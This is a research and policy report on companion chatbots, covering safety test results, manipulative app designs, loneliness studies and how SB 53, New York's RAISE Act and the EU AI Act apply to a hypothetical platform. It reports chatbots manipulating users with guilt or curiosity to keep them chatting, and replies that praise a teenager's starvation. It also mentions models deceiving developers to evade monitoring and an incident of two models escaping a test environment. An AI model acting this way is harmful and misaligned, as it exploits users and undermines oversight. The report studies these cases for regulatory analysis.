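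Fine-tuning a model for role-play can also make it less safe. In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to play roles. Its role-play score rose from 21.50 to 27.62, but its average score on three safety tests fell from 95.06 to 83.32. A likely reason is that role-play dialogues train the model to stay in character and contain few refusals. The operator of the example platform also fine-tuned its base model for role-play, so it can't assume that the developer's published safety scores still apply.

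A chatbot can refuse a request without breaking character. For *Beyond Her* (2026), Deng, Xie and colleagues built a platform modelled on Character.AI, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and had 102 adults in Australia use it for a week. When participants asked for explicit sex or made hateful remarks, the characters declined in their own voices, sometimes with a joke. They rarely refused violent content. When a participant asked about self-harm, Walter White, the drug maker from *Breaking Bad*, answered in character that he would choose death over prison and explained why. The answer suits the character, but Deng and colleagues worry that the system can't tell whether a user is asking about the story or about their own life.

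Operators may have commercial reasons not to train their characters to refuse more often. Some participants reported a lower mood after a character turned them down. Popular characters were also less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms that Wei and colleagues tested, although the difference was statistically significant on only eight. An operator that earns money from time spent in the app might not want to risk more refusals, even though neither result proves that refusals drive users away.

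Which personas look dangerous also depends on the test. Wei and colleagues found that characters with conventional professions were among the safest, and they trained a classifier to predict which characters would be less safe. Yet the Therapist character did worst with suicidal users. A professional persona may fit with caution about fraud, but it may also encourage a desperate person to treat the chat as medical care. If the example platform screened new personas with a tool trained only on questions about crime and misinformation, Dr Mira, the psychotherapist persona, would probably pass.

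### How long conversations change the replies

Two teams have studied how chatbots' responses change as a conversation gets longer, with apparently opposite results. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven language models play eight fictional characters in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue at ten points and inserted test requests there. Some requests were harmful, and others only sounded harmful, such as asking how to "kill" a computer program.

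At the start of the dialogue, the models playing a character answered more of the harmful requests than the same models without one, but they refused more as the dialogue went on. Google's Gemma 3, playing the vampire Lestat, initially answered a question about how to cause someone the most pain, but refused it after 102 rounds. The models were also losing their characters' style, knowledge and personality, and sounding more like ordinary assistants. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the character description is diluted as the conversation grows. If so, the models become safer because the role-play breaks down, and an operator that fine-tunes its model to stay in character may never see that improvement. When the dialogue had centred on the character, the models also came to refuse more harmless requests.

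*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that longer conversations were more likely to contain unsafe behaviour by the chatbot. The team wrote 1,300 settings, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm, including self-harm, manipulation and control. Each setting paired a simulated user with a companion character and a situation. Ten language models played the companions, and the team ran every setting at four lengths. On average, 9.80% of one-turn conversations contained unsafe behaviour, compared with 19.71% at three turns, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven. Only 16.42% of the seven-turn conversations that failed had an unsafe first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed most of the failures.

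The contrast probably comes from what the user says during the conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues filled their dialogues with interview questions and everyday tasks, then introduced an unrelated harmful request. The simulated users in *CompanionSafe* had instructions to press the companion towards a particular harm. Small talk may weaken a persona, while sustained pressure may weaken the model's resistance. The seven-turn results also have a simpler explanation, which is that a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. If every reply had an independent 9.80% chance of being unsafe, about half of all seven-turn conversations would contain an unsafe reply. The rise to 28.14% therefore doesn't show that later replies are more dangerous than earlier ones.

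The choice of base model affected unsafe rates more than length did. Averaged over the four lengths, the rates ranged from 3.80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.18% for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B. Another open-weight model, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, had a rate of 6.99%, so the operator of the example platform could probably make its service much safer without renting a model from a leading laboratory. It would still have to watch for harms specific to relationships, because even GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model overall, failed in 27.00% of conversations in the "infidelity" category.

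### Filters and the problem of context

Output filters are another safeguard, but they can miss harm that depends on earlier messages. Suppose a 16-year-old on the example platform tells Dr Mira that she has promised herself not to eat until Sunday. Three evenings later, the girl says that she has kept her promise and feels strong for the first time in weeks. Dr Mira replies that keeping a promise to yourself takes courage, and that she is proud of the girl. Dr Mira is praising her for starving herself, but a filter can detect this only if it checks the reply together with the earlier message.

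*CompanionSafe* presents CompanionGuard, a filter that reads the conversation as well as the latest reply. Each failed conversation provided two training examples, one ending just before the first unsafe reply and the other just after it, so that the filter would learn where the conversation went wrong. CompanionGuard is a version of Llama Guard 3, an existing filter from Meta, fine-tuned on 16,846 such examples.

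CompanionGuard correctly classified 73.51% of 857 new examples as safe or unsafe, compared with 59.63% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which used the same list of harms. For catching unsafe replies, CompanionGuard had an F1 score of 77.46%. F1 combines the share of unsafe replies a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A filter that flagged everything would have scored about 76%, because 528 of the examples were unsafe. CompanionGuard's main advantage was in naming the kind of harm, where its average F1 was 68.31%, against 37.36% for OpenAI's filter. It still did poorly on manipulation, at 46.15%, and on disregard for the user, at 24.00%.

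Real conversations are even harder to classify. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 general language models on 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. The models had to sort the conversations into eight kinds of harm or none, and their accuracy ranged from 26% to 86%. Every model was wrong about more than a fifth of the conversations it labelled as manipulation. CompanionGuard's F1 for unsafe content on the same dataset was only 59.32%.

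False alarms were common too. One model from the French company Mistral flagged 417 of the 465 harmless conversations (90%), while the most lenient model flagged 3%. Some models mistook a horror story co-written by a user and Replika for physical aggression. Ren and colleagues had selected conversations that several models had already flagged, so a filter would raise fewer false alarms in ordinary chat. Even so, a strict filter on a character platform would interrupt a great deal of fiction, and a lenient one would let Dr Mira's praise through.

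Counting flagged messages is also a poor way to find the users who need help. In the Australian trial, an automated filter and two researchers together flagged 24.1% of exchanges from participants with low scores for depression, loneliness and anxiety, but only 6.0% to 11.8% of exchanges from the three more vulnerable groups. Most of the flagged exchanges involved violence or harassment, and one example of harassment was the Spider-Man character Miles Morales talking about greedy "fat cats". In one group of ten mildly distressed participants, depression scores fell during the week of use and rose again afterwards. The rebound justifies only further study, because the group is so small and the test statistic that Deng and colleagues report is too small for the significance they claim.

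### What the tests leave out

The simulated users are meant to provoke failures. Juneja and Lomidze rejected language models that kept breaking off sensitive role-play, and *CompanionSafe* used the simulator that had drawn out the most unsafe behaviour overall. The resulting rates describe how companions behave under pressure, not how often ordinary conversations go wrong, so it would be a mistake to multiply them by a platform's number of users.

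In other ways, the tests may understate the risk. Sewell Setzer used Character.AI for about ten months, whereas the suicide test lasted 20 turns. A simulated user can't lose sleep, drop friends or come to depend on the chatbot. The Australian trial involved real people, but it responsibly excluded anyone with a current serious mental-health condition or in psychiatric treatment. It therefore reveals little about the people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous.

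Language models did most of the scoring, and human checks on them were limited. *CompanionSafe* reports near-perfect agreement between its judge, Claude Sonnet 5, and human labels. But the judge only had to decide whether a companion had shown one specified behaviour, which is easier than deciding whether a sympathetic reply was harmful. For *AICompanionBench*, one person labelled the conversations and then revised the labels after seeing the 20 models' answers, so the benchmark may make those models look more accurate than they are.

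Operators can also change a product the day after a test, often without announcing it. If Character.AI's buyer replaced the underlying model, the results above would no longer describe the current service. Outsiders can repeat a test through the public app, but they can't tell whether a failure came from the base model, the fine-tuning, the character description or a missing filter. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation applies to their own results.

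Deng and colleagues propose that developers of base models test them with a wide range of personas and disclose the failures, and that platforms audit the personas, memory and settings they actually use. On the example platform, this audit would never be finished, because users publish new personas every day. The operator could test the most popular ones by hand and sample the rest, as Wei and colleagues did, but a persona like Dr Mira might talk to thousands of teenagers before the operator tested it.

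## Designs that build attachment, and what they do to users

A chatbot that never gives a dangerous reply can still take up more of a user's life than they want. Evidence on how people become attached comes from inspections of the apps and from studies that follow users for weeks or months.

### What five popular apps contain

Rauh and colleagues, at Trinity College Dublin, started from a list of more than 130 companion apps. They kept those that focused on simulated relationships and let users customise characters, then chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 a researcher went through each app with a fixed script in three stages: signing up and creating a character, exploring everything available without paying, and trying the paid features before cancelling the subscription. The whole team annotated recordings of the first stage. For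 the other two stages, two researchers annotated each app independently, then compared notes.

The annotators recorded 276 instances of dark patterns, which are interface designs that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended this. In 87 cases, the app withheld, delayed or distorted information, for example by claiming that a character had "infinite" memory. In another 100, the app skewed the user's choices, often by placing a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. The remaining 89 fitted neither group and included many pop-up advertisements. The annotators disagreed about 23 of the cases, mostly over when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. Apps with more screens have more to count, so the totals are a poor basis for ranking the apps.

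The terms of use gave users little protection. All five companies made users responsible for their own safety and for what the chatbot wrote. Every company except Replika's maker reserved the right to change the terms immediately and without notice.

### Memory and simulated feelings

Memory is a likely cause of attachment, because a companion that asks how your sister's exam went seems like a friend who listens. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Only some of the participants got a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations.

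Participants noticed the difference, but memory did not make the chatbot more engaging or likeable, and it had no effect on their emotional or social health. It did make them slightly more likely to see the chatbot as a friend, by 3 points on a 100-point scale. A month of short chats can't show how years of shared history would affect users, or how much harder that history makes it to leave. Companies still sell memory. Paradot told the user that it was creating memories, but when the researcher tapped to see them, it showed an offer to upgrade.

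The chatbot's manner mattered more. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B with a "steering vector", a set of numbers they added or subtracted in varying amounts. Adding it made the chatbot joke, express emotions, claim to have had experiences and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. People who talked to the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6.0 points out of 100, and a stronger wish for AI company in future, by 5.8 points. Both effects peaked at a moderate setting, and the warmest version put some people off.

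Participants also rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session but only 4 points more at the twentieth. Sadness at parting rose over the same month, although mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this combination to addiction, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They found the pattern in 23.0% of participants, and estimate that warm chatbots produced one extra case for every 23 people, or one in 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters. The pattern comes from questionnaire answers, and nobody diagnosed the participants with an addiction.

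The trial can't separate the effect of simulated feelings from the effects of the jokes and the interest in the user, because the vector changed all three together. The commercial apps also combine all three. Rauh and colleagues noted 171 human-like features, of which 61 suggested that a character had inner states such as emotions or hunger. Characters spoke of their attachment to the user almost from the first conversation.

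### Unprompted messages, levels and paid intimacy

Unprompted messages give users a reason to return when they aren't thinking about the app. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. Linky and Paradot also gave users in-app currency for switching notifications on. In some apps, the character expressed worry when the user had been away, which made a reminder to open the app look like a friend's concern.

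Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users a daily reward for logging in and measured their relationship with the character in levels. Certain actions raised the level, and higher levels unlocked features such as greater "intimacy" with the character. Someone who has spent weeks reaching a level has a reason to stay even if they don't enjoy the conversation.

The apps also sell closeness directly. Users can buy items for a character with in-app currency, which makes it harder to see how much real money they are spending. Replika placed the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens and had it respond warmly to purchases. Linky put its daily reward on the subscription page, so users collecting it would see the prices every day.

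Rauh and colleagues documented these features but did not measure whether they made people stay longer or spend more. Games have used daily rewards and levels for years, so the designs probably have these effects, but the harm to companion users is an inference.

### Guilt and curiosity at parting

One tactic researchers have tested directly is what a chatbot says when the user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) argues that this moment matters because people often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a goodbye. The share was more than half in the longest conversations, so the heaviest users give a chatbot the most chances to keep them talking.

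De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock farewell, and two of them judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. The researchers call these "real farewells", although no real user was trying to leave. The share of manipulative replies was 59.0% on PolyBuzz, 57.0% on Talkie, 31.0% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none.

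In an experiment testing whether such replies work, 1,161 US adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then chose a farewell. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
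| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaining that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protesting that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the plain goodbye did. The hint made people curious, and other replies made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. Among 250 participants who wrote again after a manipulative reply, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

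Guilt had no measurable effect, and the plea designed to cause it was the weakest tactic. That may be because participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilt and shame about deleting or neglecting a companion, and one who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it.

The experiment shows that a single sentence can delay someone's exit, but even the longest average delay exceeded that after a plain goodbye by less than 90 seconds. Participants also said goodbye because the required time was up, not because they needed to sleep or do homework. It is unknown whether such delays add up to dependence over months.

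Competition between apps may not remove the most effective tactic, the hint. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The arm-grabbing reply scored 73.8 out of 100 and the hint 43.0, about the same as a neutral reply. An operator could therefore use the hint without losing many customers. It might also do so unintentionally, since a model trained on fiction can write a clinging character without instructions.

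### Loneliness and time with other people

The main evidence of benefit is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by a team that again included De Freitas. Its 2024 preprint describes an experiment in which 296 people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Some of those talking to a chatbot thought it was human. The chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching YouTube or doing nothing. The team excluded about half of its 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, but the results held when it included them.

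Users give similar accounts. Of 14,440 App Store reviews of Replika, 19.5% mentioned loneliness, and 89.2% of those were positive. People the app disappointed may have left without writing a review, so these figures can't show how often it helps. The experiment avoids that problem, but it measured loneliness right after a single chat.

Longer trials have not found a lasting benefit. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted a student became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking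 to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at about 9%. However, the study provided the texting partners, and many lonely people have no one to text.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had 183 adults either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no overall effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it affected their relationships more. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). That counts against the claim that companion chatbots are inherently addictive, at least for paid study participants.

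The four-week British trial helps explain how the short and long studies can both be right, since a companion can ease loneliness for an evening without reducing it a month later. Warm chatbots improved mood straight after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 compared with cold ones, but the improvement shrank over the month. By the end, they had made no difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being.

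People who choose companions for themselves may use them far more than trial participants do. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The links were weak, and use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later. The researchers measured in-person contact only once, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced friends or people with few friends turned to chatbots.

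Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots for company, and that use may also make them lonelier. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who felt less connected to others later used chatbots more for company. Greater use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but it did not predict less connection on a broader, more stable measure. They warn against strong conclusions because the analysis was exploratory.

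Only an experiment can show whether AI takes people away from one another, and the closest one studied general-purpose assistants rather than companion chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group was a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person, but its general well-being did not change. Some participants asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT.

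Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey compared with 14% of the two-week group, so the small effect needs to be replicated. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks. If asking it for a recipe can replace a call to a parent, a companion that offers conversation might replace more contact with other people, but nobody in this trial gave up a companion.

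### Which harms are well evidenced

Randomised experiments with adults support the claims that manipulative goodbyes from a chatbot keep people in a chat after they have tried to leave, and that a warm, human-like manner increases attachment without improving health. The effects are modest, and the second was measured on a research chatbot. The claim that companions make people lonelier or replace their friends rests mainly on correlations. Severe dependence, in which someone loses sleep, work or relationships, appears in individual cases, but these studies don't show how common it is or which features cause it. A regulator would need evidence on both to enforce a ban on inducing dependence.

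There is much less evidence on minors. The trials above recruited adults or university students, and both Character.AI surveys by the Stanford team, including *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), recruited adults. For minors, there are only cases such as Sewell Setzer's and surveys of what teenagers do. Rauh and colleagues argue that children are especially vulnerable because they are still learning what a relationship is. This is a plausible reason for caution, but the argument rests on child development, not on a measured effect. Researchers would struggle to justify assigning 14-year-olds to spend a month with a chatbot designed to increase attachment, so lawmakers may have to decide about minors without a trial.

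### Whether adults should be free to choose

Suppose a 70-year-old widower talks to a persona on the example platform every evening. He knows it is software, he can afford it, and it makes the evenings easier. The average results give the state little reason to stop him, and a restriction could hurt him. De Freitas and colleagues describe some users reacting with something like grief when Replika removed erotic role-play. Advice to text a stranger instead would not help him if he had nobody to text.

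One reply is that choosing to start using an app doesn't mean agreeing to everything it does afterwards. If a user says goodnight and the persona hints at a secret, what the user does in the next few minutes is a poor guide to what they want. Knox and colleagues distinguish two levels of desire. Someone trying to stop smoking wants a cigarette now but also wants not to want it, and giving them one satisfies only the first desire. A companion designed to satisfy every immediate wish can fail its user in the same way.

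That argument can justify too much. Adults are allowed to smoke, and a regulator can't know which of the widower's desires he would stand by. He may have thought it over and decided he prefers the persona's company to an evening class. The argument is more convincing where people can state their wishes in advance, such as by setting a bedtime after which the app sends no messages and lets them leave the conversation.

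Knox and colleagues also change what counts as harm by comparing a user's life with a companion both to life without one and to life with a better-designed one. The widower could be happier than he would be alone but still worse off than he would be with a better-designed companion, if the persona begs him to stay whenever his daughter rings. On this view the real choice is between designs, and a companion can let people leave without pleading, as Flourish does.

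Some restrictions would be worse for users than others. A ban on manipulative goodbyes would remove something participants did not enjoy. Limiting warmth would remove part of what people come for, since participants in the British trial still found the warm chatbots more engaging after a month. Limiting memory would also have a downside for users, and that trial offers little evidence that it would reduce attachment.

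Age complicates the argument because some of the people with the most to gain are also among those researchers worry about most. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas names older people and young men in their teens and twenties as the loneliest groups, and suggests that chatbots aimed at them would need careful design and perhaps regulation. A rule that protects users until they turn 18 and then leaves the choice to them would protect only the younger members of the second group.

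## Rules for the most powerful AI models

Laws on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, require risk assessments and incident reports, which general consumer law does not. These requirements apply mostly to companies that train such models. The main laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". None of the three covers the example platform, and only the EU's list of harms comes close to including the dangers of companion chatbots.

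### Thresholds, harms and duties

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Annual revenue that triggers the fullest duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | No revenue test |
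| Harm | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, from listed kinds of conduct | The same | Large effects on health, safety, rights or society |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |

The enacted text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by both the harm and the model's conduct. A frontier model must threaten to contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft. Future of Privacy Forum's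 *California's SB 53* lists the casualties and the kinds of conduct as if any one were enough, but the enacted text requires both the harm and the conduct.

If 60 people died by suicide over a year after the same chatbot encouraged them, the total would be above 50, but the deaths would be 60 separate incidents. Encouraging suicide is also hard to fit into the list of conduct.

The rules on incident reports come slightly closer to covering companion chatbots. Developers must report even a single death if "loss of control" of a frontier model caused it, but a harmful reply in an ordinary chat is a weak basis for saying that the developer had lost control. Developers must also report deception by a model, but only if the model deceives them to get around monitoring and this increases catastrophic risk. They would not have to report a companion under this rule for deceiving its user to prolong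 a chat.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports. It requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers above the revenue threshold must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

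New York rewrote its law in 2026 to match California's more closely. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the amounts in the earlier version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Injured people cannot sue under the Act. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

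The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and its list of harms is much wider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes effects on public health, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". A large rise in emotional dependence could count as an effect on public health. But the definition also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Since people also grow attached to much weaker models, a developer could argue that attachment does not meet that condition.

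Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For the rest, the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

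### The arithmetic for the example platform

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. Roughly two of them go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The operator of the example platform fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 2.1 × 10²¹ operations

If the base model's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that took far more:

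6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of the operator's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 10²³ | 48 |
| EU: one third of the base model's training | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| SB 53 and RAISE: frontier model | 10²⁶ | 48,000 |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the computing operations used in both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. For the example platform, the total is still about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, because the fine-tuning adds only one part in 3,000. This is about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in each law. A model of this size would have to be trained on about 238 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The platform's revenue of $40 million is also less than a tenth of the $500 million threshold.

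If the operator fine-tuned an open-weight model that had already been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the result would be a frontier model, because these laws include the original training run in the total. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the operator would have used only 2.1 × 10²¹ operations. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine reads the RAISE Act as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. That list does not mention companies that retrain a model, so a court would have to settle whether the operator is a frontier developer. Either way, the operator's revenue would be too low for the heaviest duties to apply.

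### The EU's one-third rule

The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the example platform, the original training and the fine-tuning involve the same 70 billion parameters, so their computing power can be compared by the number of tokens. The operator would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens to become the provider, and it used 5 billion.

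Some developers do not disclose how much computing power they used in training. If the operator could neither find out nor estimate the figure, the guidelines would replace the one-third test with a fixed amount. For a base model without systemic risk, that amount is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. The operator would exceed it by fine-tuning on about 79 billion tokens. A platform that trained on its users' chats might have that much text, since 2 million users averaging about 40,000 tokens each would produce about 80 billion.

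Crossing that threshold would do little for users. The operator would have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data, but it would not have to test how Dr Mira responds to a teenager who has stopped eating. Only a company that heavily modifies a systemic-risk model takes on the duties to assess and reduce risk.

The operator could also become the provider of the whole model because some developers' licences exclude the EU. If a developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, and the operator obtains the model elsewhere and builds it into a chatbot that it offers in the EU, the Commission considers the operator to be the model's provider, however little fine-tuning it has done. The operator would then be responsible for documenting a training run it had no part in.

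The base model in the example is also fairly close to the EU's systemic-risk threshold, at 63% of 10²⁵ operations. It would have passed the threshold if its developer had trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The risk duties would still have fallen on the developer, which could have tested the original model but not the personas, memory and notifications that the operator added later.

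The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. One criterion is the number of registered users, so a modest model behind a very popular companion app could in principle qualify. The Commission would be designating the model rather than the app, so the duties would again fall on the model's provider.

Small operators may also not receive information about the models they use. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to tell companies that build on their models what those models can and cannot do. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. Open-weight models do not always qualify for this exemption. For example, the Commission does not treat a licence as free and open-source if it requires a further agreement once a product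 has a certain number of users.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce it. The Act's separate rules for finished products can still cover the platform, because when a chatbot is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the system separately. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains this distinction for AI agents.

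### When a large developer runs the companion

A large developer that runs companions on its own models, as xAI does in Grok, cannot say that another business made them. If a model passes the thresholds, the developer's transparency report under SB 53 must give the model's intended uses, so a developer that built the model for companionship would have to disclose that. If it substantially modified a frontier model to play companions, it would have to publish a new report.

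The assessments in that report would still concern catastrophic risk. A developer could meet every duty in SB 53 without measuring whether users lose sleep because of its characters. The ban on misleading statements is likewise limited to what developers say about catastrophic risk and about following their own frameworks. A false claim that a companion never encourages dependence would fall under consumer law.

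The revenue test in SB 53 and the RAISE Act applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. A social network with $100 billion in revenue could offer companion chatbots to every teenager on its service without having any duties under either law, as long as it ran them on a small model and had trained no frontier model.

### Harmful manipulation in the EU code of practice

Harmful manipulation is the one risk category in the EU's rules for the most advanced AI models that could cover how companion chatbots treat their users. Providers of these models must address it, alongside cybersecurity, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that every company signing the safety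 chapter must assess. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025, while Meta, which also offers AI characters, declined to sign the code.

The code describes harmful manipulation as strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This description fits a propaganda campaign much better than it fits a companion chatbot that pleads with someone not to log off, even though such replies kept people chatting in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments.

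A regulator could still argue that a developer with hundreds of millions of users would be changing the behaviour of a large population if it trained its model to keep them talking and the model learned to use guilt or suspense. The developer could answer that it never intended that result, that each delay in ending a conversation was short, and that small models use the same tactics. The answer about intent is weaker if the developer had measured the effect and left it in place. The answer about small models could succeed, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

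Enforcement may matter more than the definition. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its new powers began. Those staff also have to deal with cyberattacks and loss of control. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The same article describes new channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on a model to complain to the EU's AI Office. A parent could use the public channel, but would have to show that the model's provider was at fault, and that provider may not be the company that made the app.

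### What institutes and laboratories test

Government bodies have begun to examine emotional reliance, mostly through research. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute took part in the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority helped run the simulated suicide conversations. Neither study was used to decide whether a company could release a product.

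The British trial could serve as a model for a pre-release test, but developers might avoid it because four weeks is a long time for a company that releases a new model every month or two. A shorter trial, however, would have missed most of the rise in sadness at parting.

OpenAI announced narrower tests in October 2025, when it said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. It scored replies in difficult conversations by whether they followed its own guidance, such as encouraging contact with other people. An updated GPT-5 followed the guidance in 97% of its replies, up from 50% for the earlier version.

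The improvement is in the model's replies in conversations that OpenAI chose. OpenAI also wrote the guidance and ran the grading. A model could pass this grading and still leave users more attached after a month, because a reply that recommends calling a friend may be one of fifty warm replies that evening.

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At 900 million weekly users, that would be 1.35 million people. The estimate depends on how the company recognises attachment in a chat, and it does not measure how many of those people were worse off. None of the three laws clearly required OpenAI to publish the estimate, and the company could stop publishing such figures.

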